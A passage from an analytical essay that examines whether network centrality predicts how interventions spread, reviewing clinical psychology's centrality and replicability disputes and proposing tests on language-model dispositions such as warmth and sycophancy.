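Changing the most central disposition doesn't necessarily move the others most, even if the network is estimated without error. Centrality measures how strongly a disposition is connected to the others, regardless of which influences which, while spillover depends only on how strongly that disposition influences the others.

The belief that central nodes make the best targets comes from clinical psychology, where researchers call it the centrality hypothesis. According to Fried and colleagues, someone who develops a central symptom is more likely to develop others than someone who develops a peripheral one. Researchers hoped that treating a central symptom would likewise relieve others. *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks* (Spiller, Levi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of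 sleep. If sleep is central because it affects concentration and irritability, improving a patient's sleep should improve the other two as well, and the whole disorder might eventually resolve.

Developers could use a valid centrality score to estimate, with little effort, how widely a change might spread. Before training a language model to be warmer, for example, they could look up how central warmth is and decide how many other dispositions to test.

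### Why the most central node can have little influence

In the three-disposition example, warmth and risk-taking each have an edge to sycophancy and none to each other, so sycophancy is the most central on every measure. Three one-way causal arrangements fit those edges equally well, and so does a network in which influence is equally strong in both directions. The table adds up how far the other two dispositions move, in standard deviations, when a developer raises one of them by 1:

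| Causal arrangement | Raise warmth (strength 0.54) | Raise sycophancy (strength 0.96) | Raise risk-taking (strength 0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth → sycophancy → risk-taking | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Warmth ← sycophancy → risk-taking | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Warmth ← sycophancy ← risk-taking | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Equal influence in both directions | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Raising sycophancy changes only risk-taking in the first row, both risk-taking and warmth in the second, and only warmth in the third. The centrality hypothesis correctly predicts which disposition's change spreads furthest in the second and fourth rows. In the third row, changing the least central disposition spreads furthest.

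Even in the fourth row, the most favourable case, a developer wouldn't need centrality. In a symmetric network, each disposition's total spillover is the sum of its ordinary correlations with the others, which the developer can calculate without estimating a network.

In a worse case, warmth and risk-taking both raise sycophancy but are independent of each other, as in the earlier example of a misleading negative edge. The strengths are then 1.32 for sycophancy, 1.13 for warmth and 1.06 for risk-taking. Sycophancy is again the most central disposition, but raising it changes neither warmth nor risk-taking.

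### How often centrality misleads

Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, simulated networks with known causal structure. Each had 10 to 50 nodes joined by arrows, and no path along the arrows returned to its starting node. They generated 5,000 cases from each network, estimated an undirected network with the graphical lasso, and compared every node's centrality with its true causal influence. They did this 500 times for each combination of network size, density and type.

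The average rank correlation between centrality and influence was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, with individual networks ranging from about −0.1 to 0.7. In networks of 30 or more nodes, the average correlation fell as the arrows became denser and eventually turned negative. In most set-ups, choosing the most central node was no better than choosing at random for finding the most influential one. Hunter and colleagues measured 24 dispositions, slightly fewer than the 30 nodes at which this decline began, and Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours, well above that number.

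The explanation is much the same as in the three-disposition example. A node at the end of many causal chains has an edge to each of its causes, and in an undirected network those edges count toward its score just as edges to its effects would. Causes that share an effect also gain an edge between them once that effect is held constant, as warmth and risk-taking did above. The more arrows there are, the more these incoming and spurious edges inflate the scores of nodes that influence very little.

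Eigenvector centrality did much better. It scores each node in proportion to the weighted sum of its neighbours' scores, so a node with well-connected neighbours scores higher. It tracked causal influence reasonably well, and better in larger, denser networks. However, the arrows in these simulations were mostly positive, with an average weight of 0.3. When Dablander and Hinne set the average to zero, the advantage of eigenvector centrality was less clear. The sign of an edge between dispositions depends partly on whether a trait is scored as caution or as boldness, so it's hard to know which simulation is the better guide for language models.

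The simulations also measured a node's influence only on the nodes it points to directly. Developers care about indirect effects too, and centrality might predict those somewhat better or worse.

### What centrality assumes

Centrality indices borrowed from social networks rest on assumptions about what moves between the nodes. *What do centrality measures measure in psychological networks?* (Bringmann, Elmer and colleagues, 2019) describes several kinds of movement. A warning sent by e-mail goes to all of a person's contacts at once, so the number of contacts is a sensible measure of that person's importance. A parcel takes the shortest route, which suits closeness and betweenness. Gossip passes from one person to the next by no particular route, so none of these three usual indices suits it. If symptoms spread at all, they might spread like the e-mail or like the gossip, and nobody has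 established which.

The indices also treat all nodes as interchangeable. Suicidal thoughts and loss of interest in sex are both symptoms of depression, but a clinician would consider suicidal thoughts more urgent even if both symptoms had the same number of edges. Similarly, a shift in a language model's self-preservation is more worrying than an equal shift in its reasoning style.

Nodes should also be distinct. Two people are clearly separate, but two questionnaire items may be near-paraphrases. Including five versions of the same disposition in a network could make all five look central.

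Bringmann and colleagues give a cautionary example from research on criminal cannabis networks. Researchers found that targeting the criminals with the highest centrality did not disrupt the trade and sometimes left the network stronger. These people's many contacts had made them easy to trace, so their high centrality reflected vulnerability more than power.

### Tests on patients

The obvious test would be to treat central symptoms in some patients and peripheral symptoms in others. When Spiller and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2020, no one had done this. Researchers had instead used an indirect procedure that Robinaugh and co-workers devised in 2016:

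1. Estimate a network from patients' symptoms at one time and calculate each symptom's centrality.
2. For each symptom, work out how much it changed in each patient, and how much all the other symptoms changed in total.
3. Correlate these two changes across patients, which gives one number per symptom.
4. Check whether that number is higher for the more central symptoms.

Robinaugh and co-workers applied it to 13 symptoms of prolonged grief in 195 bereaved people. The correlation in the last step was 0.66 for strength (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.89). These people were not in a treatment study, so the result describes how grief changes over time.

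*Does centrality in a cross-sectional network suggest intervention targets for social anxiety* (Rodebaugh, Tonge and colleagues, 2018) estimated a network from 910 people with social anxiety disorder and used it to predict change in 244 others, whose treatments included cognitive behavioural therapy, mindfulness training and exercise. Changes in the more central symptoms were more closely associated with change in the rest of the questionnaire. If these symptoms were driving the disorder, they should also have been better at predicting change on three other measures of social anxiety, but they were not.

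A much simpler statistic, how often patients had scored zero on an item before treatment, worked on all the measures. An item that few patients endorse has little room to fall, so its changes can't correlate strongly with anything. Rodebaugh and colleagues chose this statistic because it has no obvious causal meaning.

Spiller and colleagues repeated the procedure with 710 Israeli veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, using both a clinician's ratings and a questionnaire that the patients filled in. Each covered 17 symptoms. One of them, amnesia for parts of the trauma, is a known oddity that hardly goes along with the others, so they ran everything again without it. The table shows how well each statistic predicted the link between a symptom's change and change in the rest:

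| Statistic before treatment | Clinician, all symptoms | Clinician, no amnesia | Self-report, all symptoms | Self-report, no amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.24 | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Expected influence | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Predictability (variance explained by neighbours) | 0.44 | −0.05 | 0.45 | −0.04 |
| Average severity | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| How often patients lacked the symptom | −0.86 | −0.69 | −0.84 | −0.61 |

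Expected influence looked like a promising predictor only because of one symptom, amnesia, at the bottom of the graph. A symptom's average severity was a better predictor in every column, and it remained predictive when amnesia was excluded.

 

A strong relationship is still possible, though, because with only 16 symptoms, the correlation of 0.25 for expected influence has a confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.66. Spiller and colleagues calculate that the procedure needs at least 21 symptoms to detect a strong effect reliably and 64 to detect a medium one. Still, average severity passed the same test with the same 16 symptoms.

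### Why change during treatment is weak evidence

A positive result wouldn't have shown much either. The patients in these studies received broad treatments, and almost a third of the veterans received medication. Nobody changed one symptom and measured the effect on the others, so the procedure compares one set of correlations with another.

A common cause can produce a nearly perfect correlation between an item's centrality and how closely its change tracks change in the other items. Suppose that changes during treatment follow the same loadings as the earlier one-factor model (0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5), in which no disposition affects any other. The four node strengths are 0.92, 0.74, 0.59 and 0.47, and the correlations between each item's change and the total change in the other three are 0.64, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.43. These two sets of numbers correlate at 0.99. Treating any one symptom alone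 would do nothing for the rest, but a researcher would conclude from this correlation that central symptoms drive recovery.

Clinical researchers still cite this evidence in favour of the hypothesis. The introduction to *Network changes in psychopathological symptoms following cognitive behavioral therapy for social anxiety* (Wen, Velten and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,392 patients, suggests that treating central symptoms might work better. It cites Rodebaugh and colleagues' positive finding but omits the failure on other measures. Some others have become more careful. *Exploring the associations of physical activity, social anxiety, perceived stress*, a network study of Chinese college students, describes the central position of one fear as a feature of the sample that doesn't establish its clinical importance.

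### Simulated treatment

If researchers can't treat one symptom at a time, they can at least simulate it. Lunansky and co-workers introduced an algorithm for this in 2022, called NodeIdentifyR. Wu and Wang (2025), in *Simulated Intervention on Cross-Sectional Nested Data*, describe the steps:

1. Fit an Ising model to yes-or-no data on symptoms.
2. Use it to simulate 5,000 people, and count how many symptoms each one has.
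3. Lower the threshold of one symptom, usually by two standard deviations of the thresholds in the network, so that the symptom appears less readily on its own. Leave all the couplings as they are.
4. Simulate another 5,000 people and compare the average number of symptoms.
5. Repeat this for every symptom. The best target is the one that lowers the average most.

Raising the thresholds instead shows which symptoms would be most worth preventing.

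The method is easy to try on the three dispositions. Give each a threshold of −1, with a coupling of 1.5 between warmth and sycophancy and 1 between sycophancy and risk-taking. A case then shows 1.35 of the three behaviours on average. Lowering one threshold by 2 has these effects:

| Threshold lowered | Fall in the average total | Part of the fall in the other two behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.50 | 0.15 |
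| Sycophancy | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Risk-taking | 0.41 | 0.10 |

Lowering sycophancy reduces the simulated total most, as the centrality hypothesis predicts. But the Ising model has only one coupling for each pair, and the simulation applies it equally in both directions. If warmth caused sycophancy and not the reverse, making a language model less sycophantic would not change its warmth, yet the simulation would still show warmth falling by 0.14. Most of the fall in the total also comes from the target itself, which favours dispositions that are easy to lower.

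Wu and Wang present NodeIdentifyR as a way around the ambiguity of centrality. Their example is two networks with identical centrality scores. In one, a node influences four others, and in the other, those four influence it. But if both networks produce the same undirected edges, NodeIdentifyR will recommend the same target for both. Wu and Wang accept that finding a core symptom in such data requires assuming a causal process behind the edges. The simulation shows what follows from that assumption but can't test it.

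They add a multilevel version for people who belong to groups. They applied it to seven anxiety symptoms in 4,000 people from 32 regions of China, and it fitted better than the ordinary version for every symptom. It gives each region its own thresholds but the same couplings. One could treat language models as the groups and personas as the people, but the shared couplings would be a problem because the correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy that Shah and colleagues measured was strongly positive in some language models and negative in others.

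Other simulations delete symptoms altogether. In *The Differential Role of Central and Bridge Symptoms in Deactivating Psychopathological Networks*, Castro, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) removed symptoms one by one from 51 published networks. Removing the most central symptoms first broke a network into more separate pieces than removing symptoms at random, but had no clear advantage on the other measures.

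Five years later, Castro, Gysi and colleagues (2024), in *Centrality measures in psychological networks*, did the same with personal networks of 40 patients with depression or anxiety, each estimated from about 130 reports over a month. The choice of index turned out to matter a lot:

| Order of removal | Additional pieces | Increase in average path length |
|---|---|---|
| Degree (number of edges) | 2.30 | 0.74 |
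| Strength | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Random | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Removing nodes in order of strength, the centrality index that psychologists use most, broke up the networks about as well as removing them at random. When the researchers recalculated centrality after every removal, eigenvector centrality worked much better, but removing nodes by strength broke up the networks less than random removal did.

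It is unclear what these simulations mean for patients. Removing the node with the most edges removes the most edges, more or less by definition. The simulations don't model whether the other symptoms get better or worse, because they only measure the shape of the network that remains.

### What defenders can say

Supporters of the centrality hypothesis have some reasonable replies, the best of which is that most of the tests used the wrong networks. The theory is about how symptoms affect each other within one person over time, and a network of differences between people may look quite different, as with the fast typists. Castro and colleagues cite early evidence from Levinson and co-workers that choosing treatment targets by their strength in a patient's own network might improve treatment. They add that Levinson's team chose the targets only once, at the third session, although treatment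 may change which symptom is central.

A second reply is that Dablander and Hinne's simulations exclude feedback loops. Cramer and co-workers have objected to such causal methods because loops are a core part of the network theory, and because the methods assume that everyone has the same causal structure. Dablander and Hinne answer that a loop becomes an ordinary chain once time is divided finely enough. For example, tonight's insomnia causes tomorrow's worry, which causes tomorrow night's insomnia. In any case, loops help the hypothesis only if influence is about equally strong in both directions, because a node that receives much more influence than it sends can be central whether or not the network has loops.

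Better indices might also help. Researchers can choose from more than 100, and Bringmann and colleagues point to the impulse response function, a tool from economics that seems better suited to the purpose. It shows how raising one variable once, in a network estimated over time, affects the other variables at each later step. This separates outgoing from incoming influence, but it still relies on the estimated arrows being causal.

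Bringmann and colleagues also consider giving up the search for a single best target. Therapists can rarely change one symptom alone, since a patient whose mood improves will probably also go out more. Philosophers call interventions that change several things at once "fat-handed". Fine-tuning is especially fat-handed because it adjusts parameters that many dispositions share.

### A test for language models

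Developers can make the comparison that clinicians lack, because they can change each disposition of a language model separately and measure the others. No published study seems to calculate centrality from a language model's undisturbed behaviour and compare it with measured spillover, but much of the necessary data already exists. Ong and colleagues' data cover three language models and include both graded ordinary answers and the measured side effects of steering about 50 behaviours.

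The first step would be to estimate a network from the ordinary answers. It would be sensible to subtract the average score for each prompt beforehand. Otherwise two behaviours could get an edge merely because questions about code bring out both. Let $c_A$ be the strength of disposition A in this network. The spread of a change in A is the average size of the spillovers in its row of the matrix:

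$$R_A = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} |S(A \to B)|,$$

where $n$ is the number of dispositions. If the centrality hypothesis is right, $c_A$ and $R_A$ should correlate across dispositions.

A positive correlation wouldn't be enough, because several other explanations could produce one. The most obvious is that some interventions have a larger effect on their own target. Hunter and colleagues found that these interventions also had more spillover, so $R_A$ may be high because A was easy to move. To control for this, researchers could steer each behaviour until it had shifted by the same amount, or include the on-target shift as another predictor and test whether strength still improves the prediction.

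Floor and ceiling effects in language models resemble the problem of symptoms that patients rarely report. If a model is nearly always agreeable, its agreeableness scores vary little, which tends to weaken that disposition's edges in the network. There is also little room to raise agreeableness further, so training for it will probably have a small effect and little spillover. Low centrality and low spillover would then occur together even if no disposition influenced another. Because average severity predicted so well in the veterans, centrality needs to predict spillover better than the mean and variability of each disposition's scores before any intervention.

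Drift adds similar amounts to every row, which can hide real differences between them. Researchers should estimate the drift in each row from the other rows only, then subtract it. Some training runs disturb a language model more than others, and this could also be mistaken for the effect of a central target. The change in the language model's next-word probabilities on ordinary text would be a reasonable measure of that disturbance.

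Finally, the choice of behaviours could determine the result. Many of Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviours concern how elaborate an answer is. A behaviour in that group may have many edges and side effects because the list contains many similar behaviours. Grouping similar behaviours and giving each group equal weight would reduce this effect.

### Sending and receiving

A spillover matrix allows one more comparison, which no study of patients could make. Its rows show how much a disposition changes the others, and its columns show how much the others change it. These can differ a lot. Averaging the spillovers that Bhandari and colleagues measured in Llama gives:

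| Trait steered or affected | Average change it caused in the others | Average change the others caused in it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 2.81 | 2.41 |
| Openness | 2.65 | 1.90 |
| Neuroticism | 2.16 | 2.65 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.78 | 1.89 |
| Extraversion | 1.50 | 2.05 |

Openness caused the second-largest changes but was among the least affected traits, while neuroticism was the most affected but ranked third as a cause. A single strength score therefore can't correctly rank these traits both by how much change they cause and by how much they are affected, though with five traits this is only an illustration.

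If strength predicts anything in language models, it may well be how much a behaviour changes when others are steered. In Ong and colleagues' data, the size of a side effect depended much more on the affected behaviour than on the steered one, which accounted for 5% to 15% of the variance. Centrality assigns one number to each steered behaviour, so even a perfect index could explain no more than that share. It could still rank the steered behaviours correctly, but the differences between them are small compared with the differences between affected behaviours. If a strength score predicted which behaviours are most affected, a developer could use it to choose which dispositions to monitor after any intervention, but this wouldn't show that changes to central dispositions spread furthest.

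The number of dispositions limits how small a correlation such a test can detect. With 24 dispositions, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is about 0.55 or higher. With 52 steered behaviours, this threshold falls to 0.38. Adding language models helps less than it might seem, because they share the same dispositions and often the same training data.

A smaller experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could pick perhaps ten central and ten peripheral dispositions with similar averages and spreads, shift each by the same amount with several random seeds, and compare how much the other dispositions change. Even if shifting the central ones changed the others more, researchers wouldn't know why. Eagerness to please, for example, might be a common cause of warmth and many other dispositions. If training each disposition shifts that cause in proportion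 to the disposition's loading on it, the dispositions with the highest loadings will be both the most central and the ones whose training spreads furthest, even though none of them affects another. A developer could still use centrality scores to decide how much to test, but one who hopes to improve many dispositions by changing a central one would need to know whether the intervention changes the common cause.

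## Do estimated networks replicate?

The broad pattern of an estimated network usually replicates, but details such as a particular edge or the most central node do so much less reliably. Psychologists have argued about this since 2017, and much of the dispute is about what should count as replication. The dispute matters for forecasting spillover because those forecasts rely on the details.

### Two surveys of depression and anxiety

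The dispute began when Forbes, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence that psychopathology symptom networks have limited replicability*, compared symptoms of major depression and generalised anxiety in two large surveys. One covered 9,282 people in the United States and the other 8,841 in Australia. For each survey, they estimated four kinds of network:

- Association networks use plain correlations.
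- Regularised concentration networks keep the links that remain after controlling for all the other symptoms, and a lasso penalty removes the weakest.
- Relative importance networks measure how much each symptom adds to the prediction of another, so an edge can have a different weight in each direction.
- Directed acyclic graphs have arrows but no loops.

Only the association networks were stable. Across the six networks of the other three kinds (three per survey), which all control for other symptoms in some way, only 13% to 21% of the edges were consistent. In addition, 44% of the symptoms ranked as the most influential on at least one centrality index, so the rankings would have left a therapist with nearly half the symptoms as candidates for treatment.

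Plain correlations are more stable than the network's edges. In a symmetric network they also predict the total spillover, so a developer would not need the edges to forecast it.

Forbes and colleagues also split each survey into random halves ten times and estimated networks in both halves. Both halves came from the same country and used the same interview, so differences between their networks can't be due to country or interview. They found limited replicability here too.

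They suspected that measurement error was partly responsible because a single symptom is hard to measure well. The earlier chain of warmth, sycophancy and risk-taking shows how noise affects a network. If 40% of the variance in each score were noise, the three correlations would fall from 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.36, 0.30 and 0.18. The edge between warmth and sycophancy would fall from 0.54 to 0.33, making it harder to detect in two separate samples. A false edge of 0.08 would also appear between warmth and risk-taking, because a noisy measure of sycophancy can't fully account for the relationship between them. The false edge would appear in every large enough sample, so replication alone doesn't show that an edge is real.

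### The reanalysis

*False alarm?* (2017), a reanalysis by Borsboom and co-workers, reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. It found that all four kinds of network replicated very well, both between the surveys and between random halves. *Robustness and replicability of psychopathology networks*, a summary by Borsboom, Robinaugh and colleagues (2018), describes the American and Australian networks as nearly identical.

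The reanalysis attributed the difference partly to errors, including a technical one in which Forbes and colleagues departed from the established routine for estimating relative importance networks.

Another concerned skipped questions. In surveys like these, people usually hear the full list of symptoms only if they report one of the main ones, and everyone else counts as not having the rest. This can create a correlation between unrelated symptoms. Suppose 20% of people hear the full list, and half of them report insomnia and half report fatigue, with no relationship between the two. Across the whole sample, 10% of people then have each symptom and 5% have both, which gives a correlation of 0.44.

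This objection is a problem for both sides. If the two surveys had similar rules for skipping questions, those rules would create similar artificial correlations and make the networks look more alike. Some of the excellent replication in *False alarm?* may therefore reflect the structure of the interview rather than relationships among the symptoms.

Another objection in the reanalysis was that Forbes and colleagues had expected different kinds of network to match. For example, when warmth and risk-taking both raise sycophancy but are otherwise unrelated, a correct directed graph has two arrows, but a correct partial-correlation network also has a negative edge between warmth and risk-taking. The two would differ on one edge in three even with unlimited data. The figure of 13% to 21% combines such differences with differences between the surveys. The figure of 44% has a similar weakness.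 Three centrality indices in six networks would give 18 chances to rank first, so quite a few symptoms would probably do so once.

*Further evidence that psychopathology networks have limited replicability and utility*, a rejoinder by Forbes, Wright and colleagues (2017), describes all four kinds of network as attempts to reveal causal relationships among symptoms. If that is the aim, disagreement between methods does matter, because each method gives a different answer about what causes what. But then the fault lies in the causal interpretation, and the number of recurring edges is a poor measure of that fault.

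### Whole networks and single edges

The two sides could read similar results differently because they compared networks in different ways. One way is to list every edge weight in each network and correlate the lists. Suppose the true edge weights have a standard deviation of 0.10 and estimating them from about 1,000 people adds an error of about 0.03. The expected correlation between two such samples is

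$$\frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 0.92.$$

Suppose that the two strongest edges have true weights of 0.30 and 0.28. Each sample has about a 32% chance of putting them in the wrong order, so two samples will disagree 43% of the time about which edge is stronger. One researcher could correctly report that the networks correlate at 0.92, while another correctly reports that the strongest edge failed to replicate.

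Forbes and colleagues say they wanted to measure replicability the way psychologists actually interpret networks, which often means naming particular edges and central symptoms. This aim is reasonable and closer to what a developer needs. But counting edges as present or absent exaggerates small changes. An edge of 0.01 in one network and exactly zero in the other counts as a failure to replicate, although the difference would hardly affect any forecast.

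By 2018, defenders such as Borsboom and colleagues still wrote that network structure is typically consistent across studies, but they conceded that stronger inferences, such as which node is most central, had sometimes given mixed results. They also distinguished two reasons a network from the general population might not reappear in patients. The original finding may have been wrong, or the two groups may really differ.

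### Shuffling the symptoms

In another commentary on the 2017 study, Steinley, Hoffman, Brusco and Sher proposed a test of whether an estimated network differs from chance. The researcher shuffles a table of yes-or-no symptoms many times, preserving how many symptoms each person has and how many people have each symptom, and estimates a network from each shuffled table. These networks give a range of weights for every edge. If an edge's weight in the original network falls within its range, the researcher attributes the edge to chance.

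In their rejoinder, Forbes and colleagues called the commentary's findings further conclusive evidence of poor replicability. But *Investigating the utility of fixed-margin sampling in network psychometrics* later concluded that fixed-margin sampling is "not up to the task" of showing whether network results are due to chance.

An Ising network in which every pair of symptoms has the same positive coupling $J$ shows what goes wrong. If $R_p$ is the number of symptoms person $p$ has, and $C_i$ is the number of people with symptom $i$, the probability of the whole table is

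$$P(\text{table}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i C_i + \frac{J}{2}\sum_p (R_p^2 - R_p)\Big).$$

The formula depends only on the totals, which shuffling leaves unchanged, so every shuffled table is exactly as probable as the original. The test would therefore show nothing unusual about a network even if every edge were real.

The test can still be useful for a different question, whether an edge adds information beyond people's general tendency to have symptoms. A network with equal couplings corresponds to the Rasch model, the simplest factor model for yes-or-no data, in which people differ only in that tendency. An edge that fails the test may be real, but it adds little to what we'd expect from that tendency alone.

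### The second round

In 2019, Forbes and colleagues estimated networks of 16 depression and anxiety symptoms in 403 people, and again in the same people a week later. They also compared networks of 16 symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from four samples. Many details differed between the networks. They worried that two popular software checks had made the networks look trustworthy.

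Fried, van Borkulo and Epskamp replied in *On the Importance of Estimating Parameter Uncertainty in Network Psychometrics* (2020) that Forbes and colleagues had misread both checks. The first, bootstrapping, estimates how much an edge's weight would vary from sample to sample. The researcher draws 403 people at random from the original 403, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and estimates the network again. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of an edge's weights form its interval.

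Forbes and colleagues called an edge accurate if its interval excluded zero. Fried and colleagues objected that accuracy depends on the width of the interval. An interval from 0.1 to 0.8, for example, excludes zero but is too wide for the estimate to be called accurate. They added that the lasso pulls edges towards zero, so relatively few real edges have intervals that exclude zero in both samples.

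Bootstrapping can also test centrality scores. Epskamp and colleagues warned that recommending treatment for one symptom over another because it has greater strength assumes that the two strengths really differ. Fried's *new paper on stability and accuracy of psychological networks* gives the example of a network of eight nodes whose edges are all equally strong, and whose nodes are therefore equally central. A network estimated from a sample will still have a strongest edge and a most central node. If eight edges all have a true weight of 0.3, the strongest estimate in a sample of 400 people will average about 0.36 and the weakest about 0.24.

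Researchers usually summarise the stability of centrality scores with the correlation stability coefficient. They remove a growing share of the cases at random, recalculate centrality, and correlate the new scores with the originals. The coefficient is the largest share they can remove while keeping the correlation at 0.7 or higher, with 95% probability. Misitano, Tarantino and colleagues (2025), in *The Network Structure of PTSD Symptoms in Children and Adolescents*, treat 0.25 as the minimum for interpreting centrality and 0.5 as strong stability.

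In the study of 403 people, the coefficient was 0.13, so losing more than about 52 people could have changed the centrality ranking substantially. Fried and colleagues are right that this check worked, since its result was a reason not to interpret centrality at all.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. With a correlation of 0.7, a different node can easily rank first, and dropping people from a sample can't reveal a problem that affects everyone in it. A network can also be stable for a group without describing its individual members. *Robustness, Generalizability, and Heterogeneity of Dynamic Networks of Psychopathology* reports that networks estimated over time for a whole group were robust when the researchers dropped cases, but their generalisability to individuals was only fair, and much worse with a weaker penalty on edges.

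### No significant difference

The second disputed check was the network comparison test, which tests whether the networks from two samples differ. The researcher first measures the difference between the networks, for instance as the largest difference in any edge. They then pool the cases, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measure the difference again. They repeat this many times, and the p-value is the share of random divisions that produce a difference at least as large as the original one.

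The test found no significant differences between the two waves. Forbes and colleagues complained that it said this "when in fact they had a multitude of differences". Fried and colleagues answered that estimates always differ between samples, and a test is needed to show whether they differ by more than chance. Their example was two groups of 30 people with average neuroticism scores of 0.24 and 0.28. Nobody would conclude that one group is more neurotic. (The t-value they give, 1.6, doesn't match these averages, which produce about 0.13, but the argument is unaffected.)

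Still, two networks may differ even when a test finds no difference between them. Suppose an edge in a 16-node network is 0.30 in one population and 0.10 in another. A test of that edge alone would miss the difference about 73% of the time with 100 people from each population, and almost never with 1,000 from each. To show that two networks are the same for practical purposes, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters, then show that the data rule out anything larger.

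Fried and colleagues say that the test's power in this study is unknown. The simulations behind the test used continuous scores from independent samples, but this study used graded answers from the same people at two times. The criticism of Forbes and colleagues, who had assumed the power was adequate, is fair. But with unknown power, the non-significant result also gives little support to the claim that the networks were the same.

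Using the same people twice should have made replication easier than using two separate groups. Chance differences in who joined the study affected both networks alike, so the differences between them must come from changes over the week, noise in the answers, or the estimation method.

### A better choice of correlation

Fried and colleagues' more practical objection was that Forbes and colleagues estimated their networks from polychoric correlations, which treat each graded answer as a rough measure of a hidden continuous score. These estimates are biased when some combinations of answers are rare, and most people in the study had few symptoms. If 5% of 403 people gave the highest answer to each of two unrelated questions, we would expect only one person to give both, while the recommended minimum is ten.

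Replacing polychoric correlations with rank correlations improved all six measures of replication that Forbes and colleagues had used. These include:

| First-wave result | Polychoric correlations | Rank correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Edges that recurred with the same sign | 55 of 78 (71%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Edges that changed sign | 4 of 78 (5%) | 0 of 80 |
| Missing edges that stayed missing | 23 of 42 (55%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
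| Edges between depression and anxiety symptoms that recurred with the same sign | 23 of 41 (56%) | 23 of 34 (68%) |

The percentages in the top row overstate how well the networks replicated. The counts imply that the second-wave networks had about 65% of all possible edges. Ignoring signs, about 65% of the first-wave edges would therefore recur by chance if the second-wave edges were placed at random, while 76% of them actually recurred with polychoric correlations and 81% with rank correlations.

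Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by scoring it as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. Calculated from the same counts, kappa rises from about 0.30 to 0.50 with the better choice of correlation. Fried and colleagues are right that this choice matters a lot, but agreement on which edges exist was still only moderate.

### How many edges should replicate?

Fried and colleagues pointed out that nobody could say whether 75% was a good replication rate, because nobody had worked out how many edges should recur when two samples come from the same network. They added a simulator to their software so that researchers could work this out for their own data.

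A simple version needs no simulation. If a study has probability $w$ of detecting an edge, two independent studies of the same size will both detect it with probability $w^2$. For a network of 16 nodes in which each edge has its own test at the 5% level, this gives:

| True edge | One study of 403 people | Both studies of 403 people | Both studies of 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17% | 3% | 37% |
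| 0.10 | 50% | 25% | 99% |
| 0.15 | 84% | 71% | nearly 100% |
| 0.20 | 98% | 96% | nearly 100% |

When a study of 403 people finds an edge whose true weight is 0.10, a second study has only an even chance of finding it again, even if the network is real and unchanged and both teams did everything correctly. Jones, Williams and McNally made the same general point about the 2017 dispute in a Bayesian reanalysis titled *Sampling variability is not nonreplication*.

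Sampling error is a much less convincing explanation for the original surveys, though. With about 9,000 people and continuous scores, a study should detect even an edge of 0.05 more than 99% of the time. The surveys' detection rate would be lower, because yes-or-no answers about uncommon symptoms contain less information. But it's hard to see how sampling error could leave only 13% to 21% of edges consistent. If the defenders are right about those surveys, it must be mainly because of their other objections.

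Forbes, Wright and colleagues replied in *On Unreplicable Inferences in Psychopathology Symptom Networks* (2021) that networks are not very useful if two samples lead researchers to different conclusions about particular symptoms, whatever the reason. They considered this more important than whether the differences were statistically significant.

Fried and colleagues argued that failed replications can't discredit a statistical method. Many psychology findings that relied on t-tests have failed to replicate, but researchers don't take this as evidence against the t-test. Showing that the method itself is flawed would require mathematics or simulations, where the true network is known.

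These positions are more compatible than they sound, because the formula for a partial correlation can be correct even when a typical study has too few people to estimate 120 of them. It is reasonable for a statistician to defend the formula and for a clinician to refuse to choose a treatment from the estimates.

The defenders have also changed their advice in response to simulations. In 2018, Borsboom and colleagues called the standard techniques conservative, meaning more likely to leave out true edges than to include false ones. Two years later, Fried and colleagues cited simulations by Williams and co-workers in which the lasso produced more false edges than previously known when the true network was dense. They suggested considering methods without a penalty in such cases. This problem could be common, because a single latent factor produces a fully connected network.

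### No edge, or not enough data?

Two studies may differ on whether an edge exists because at least one had too little data to tell. Ordinary significance tests don't help much with this, because they can reject the hypothesis that there is no edge but can't support it (Marsman, van den Bergh and Haslbeck, 2025, *Bayesian Analysis of the Ordinal Markov Random Field*).

They use the inclusion Bayes factor instead, which measures how much the data change the odds that an edge exists:

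$$\text{BF}_{10} = \frac{P(\text{edge} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{no edge} \mid \text{data})} \bigg/ \frac{P(\text{edge})}{P(\text{no edge})}.$$

If the data raise the probability of an edge from 50% to 75%, the Bayes factor is 3. A Bayes factor of 1/3 is equally strong evidence against the edge, and a value near 1 means the data are inconclusive.

The calculation averages over all possible networks, with and without the edge. There are $2^{120}$ possible networks with sixteen nodes, or about $10^{36}$, so the software samples them, and it more often samples those that fit the data well.

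For a single partial correlation $r$ estimated from $n$ cases, a rough approximation is

$$\text{BF}_{10} \approx \frac{(1-r^2)^{-n/2}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 400 cases, it gives:

| Observed partial correlation | Bayes factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Strong evidence of no edge |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | Inconclusive |
| 0.15 | 4.7 | Weak evidence of an edge |
| 0.20 | 176 | Strong evidence of an edge |

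In the second row, a partial correlation of 0.10 in 400 people is just about significant at the 5% level, so many researchers would draw an edge there. But the Bayes factor is inconclusive and slightly favours no edge.

Small studies also have trouble showing that an edge is absent. In this approximation, the evidence for no edge is at most $\sqrt{n}$ to 1, so a study with fewer than 100 cases can't reach 10 to 1 even if the observed partial correlation is zero.

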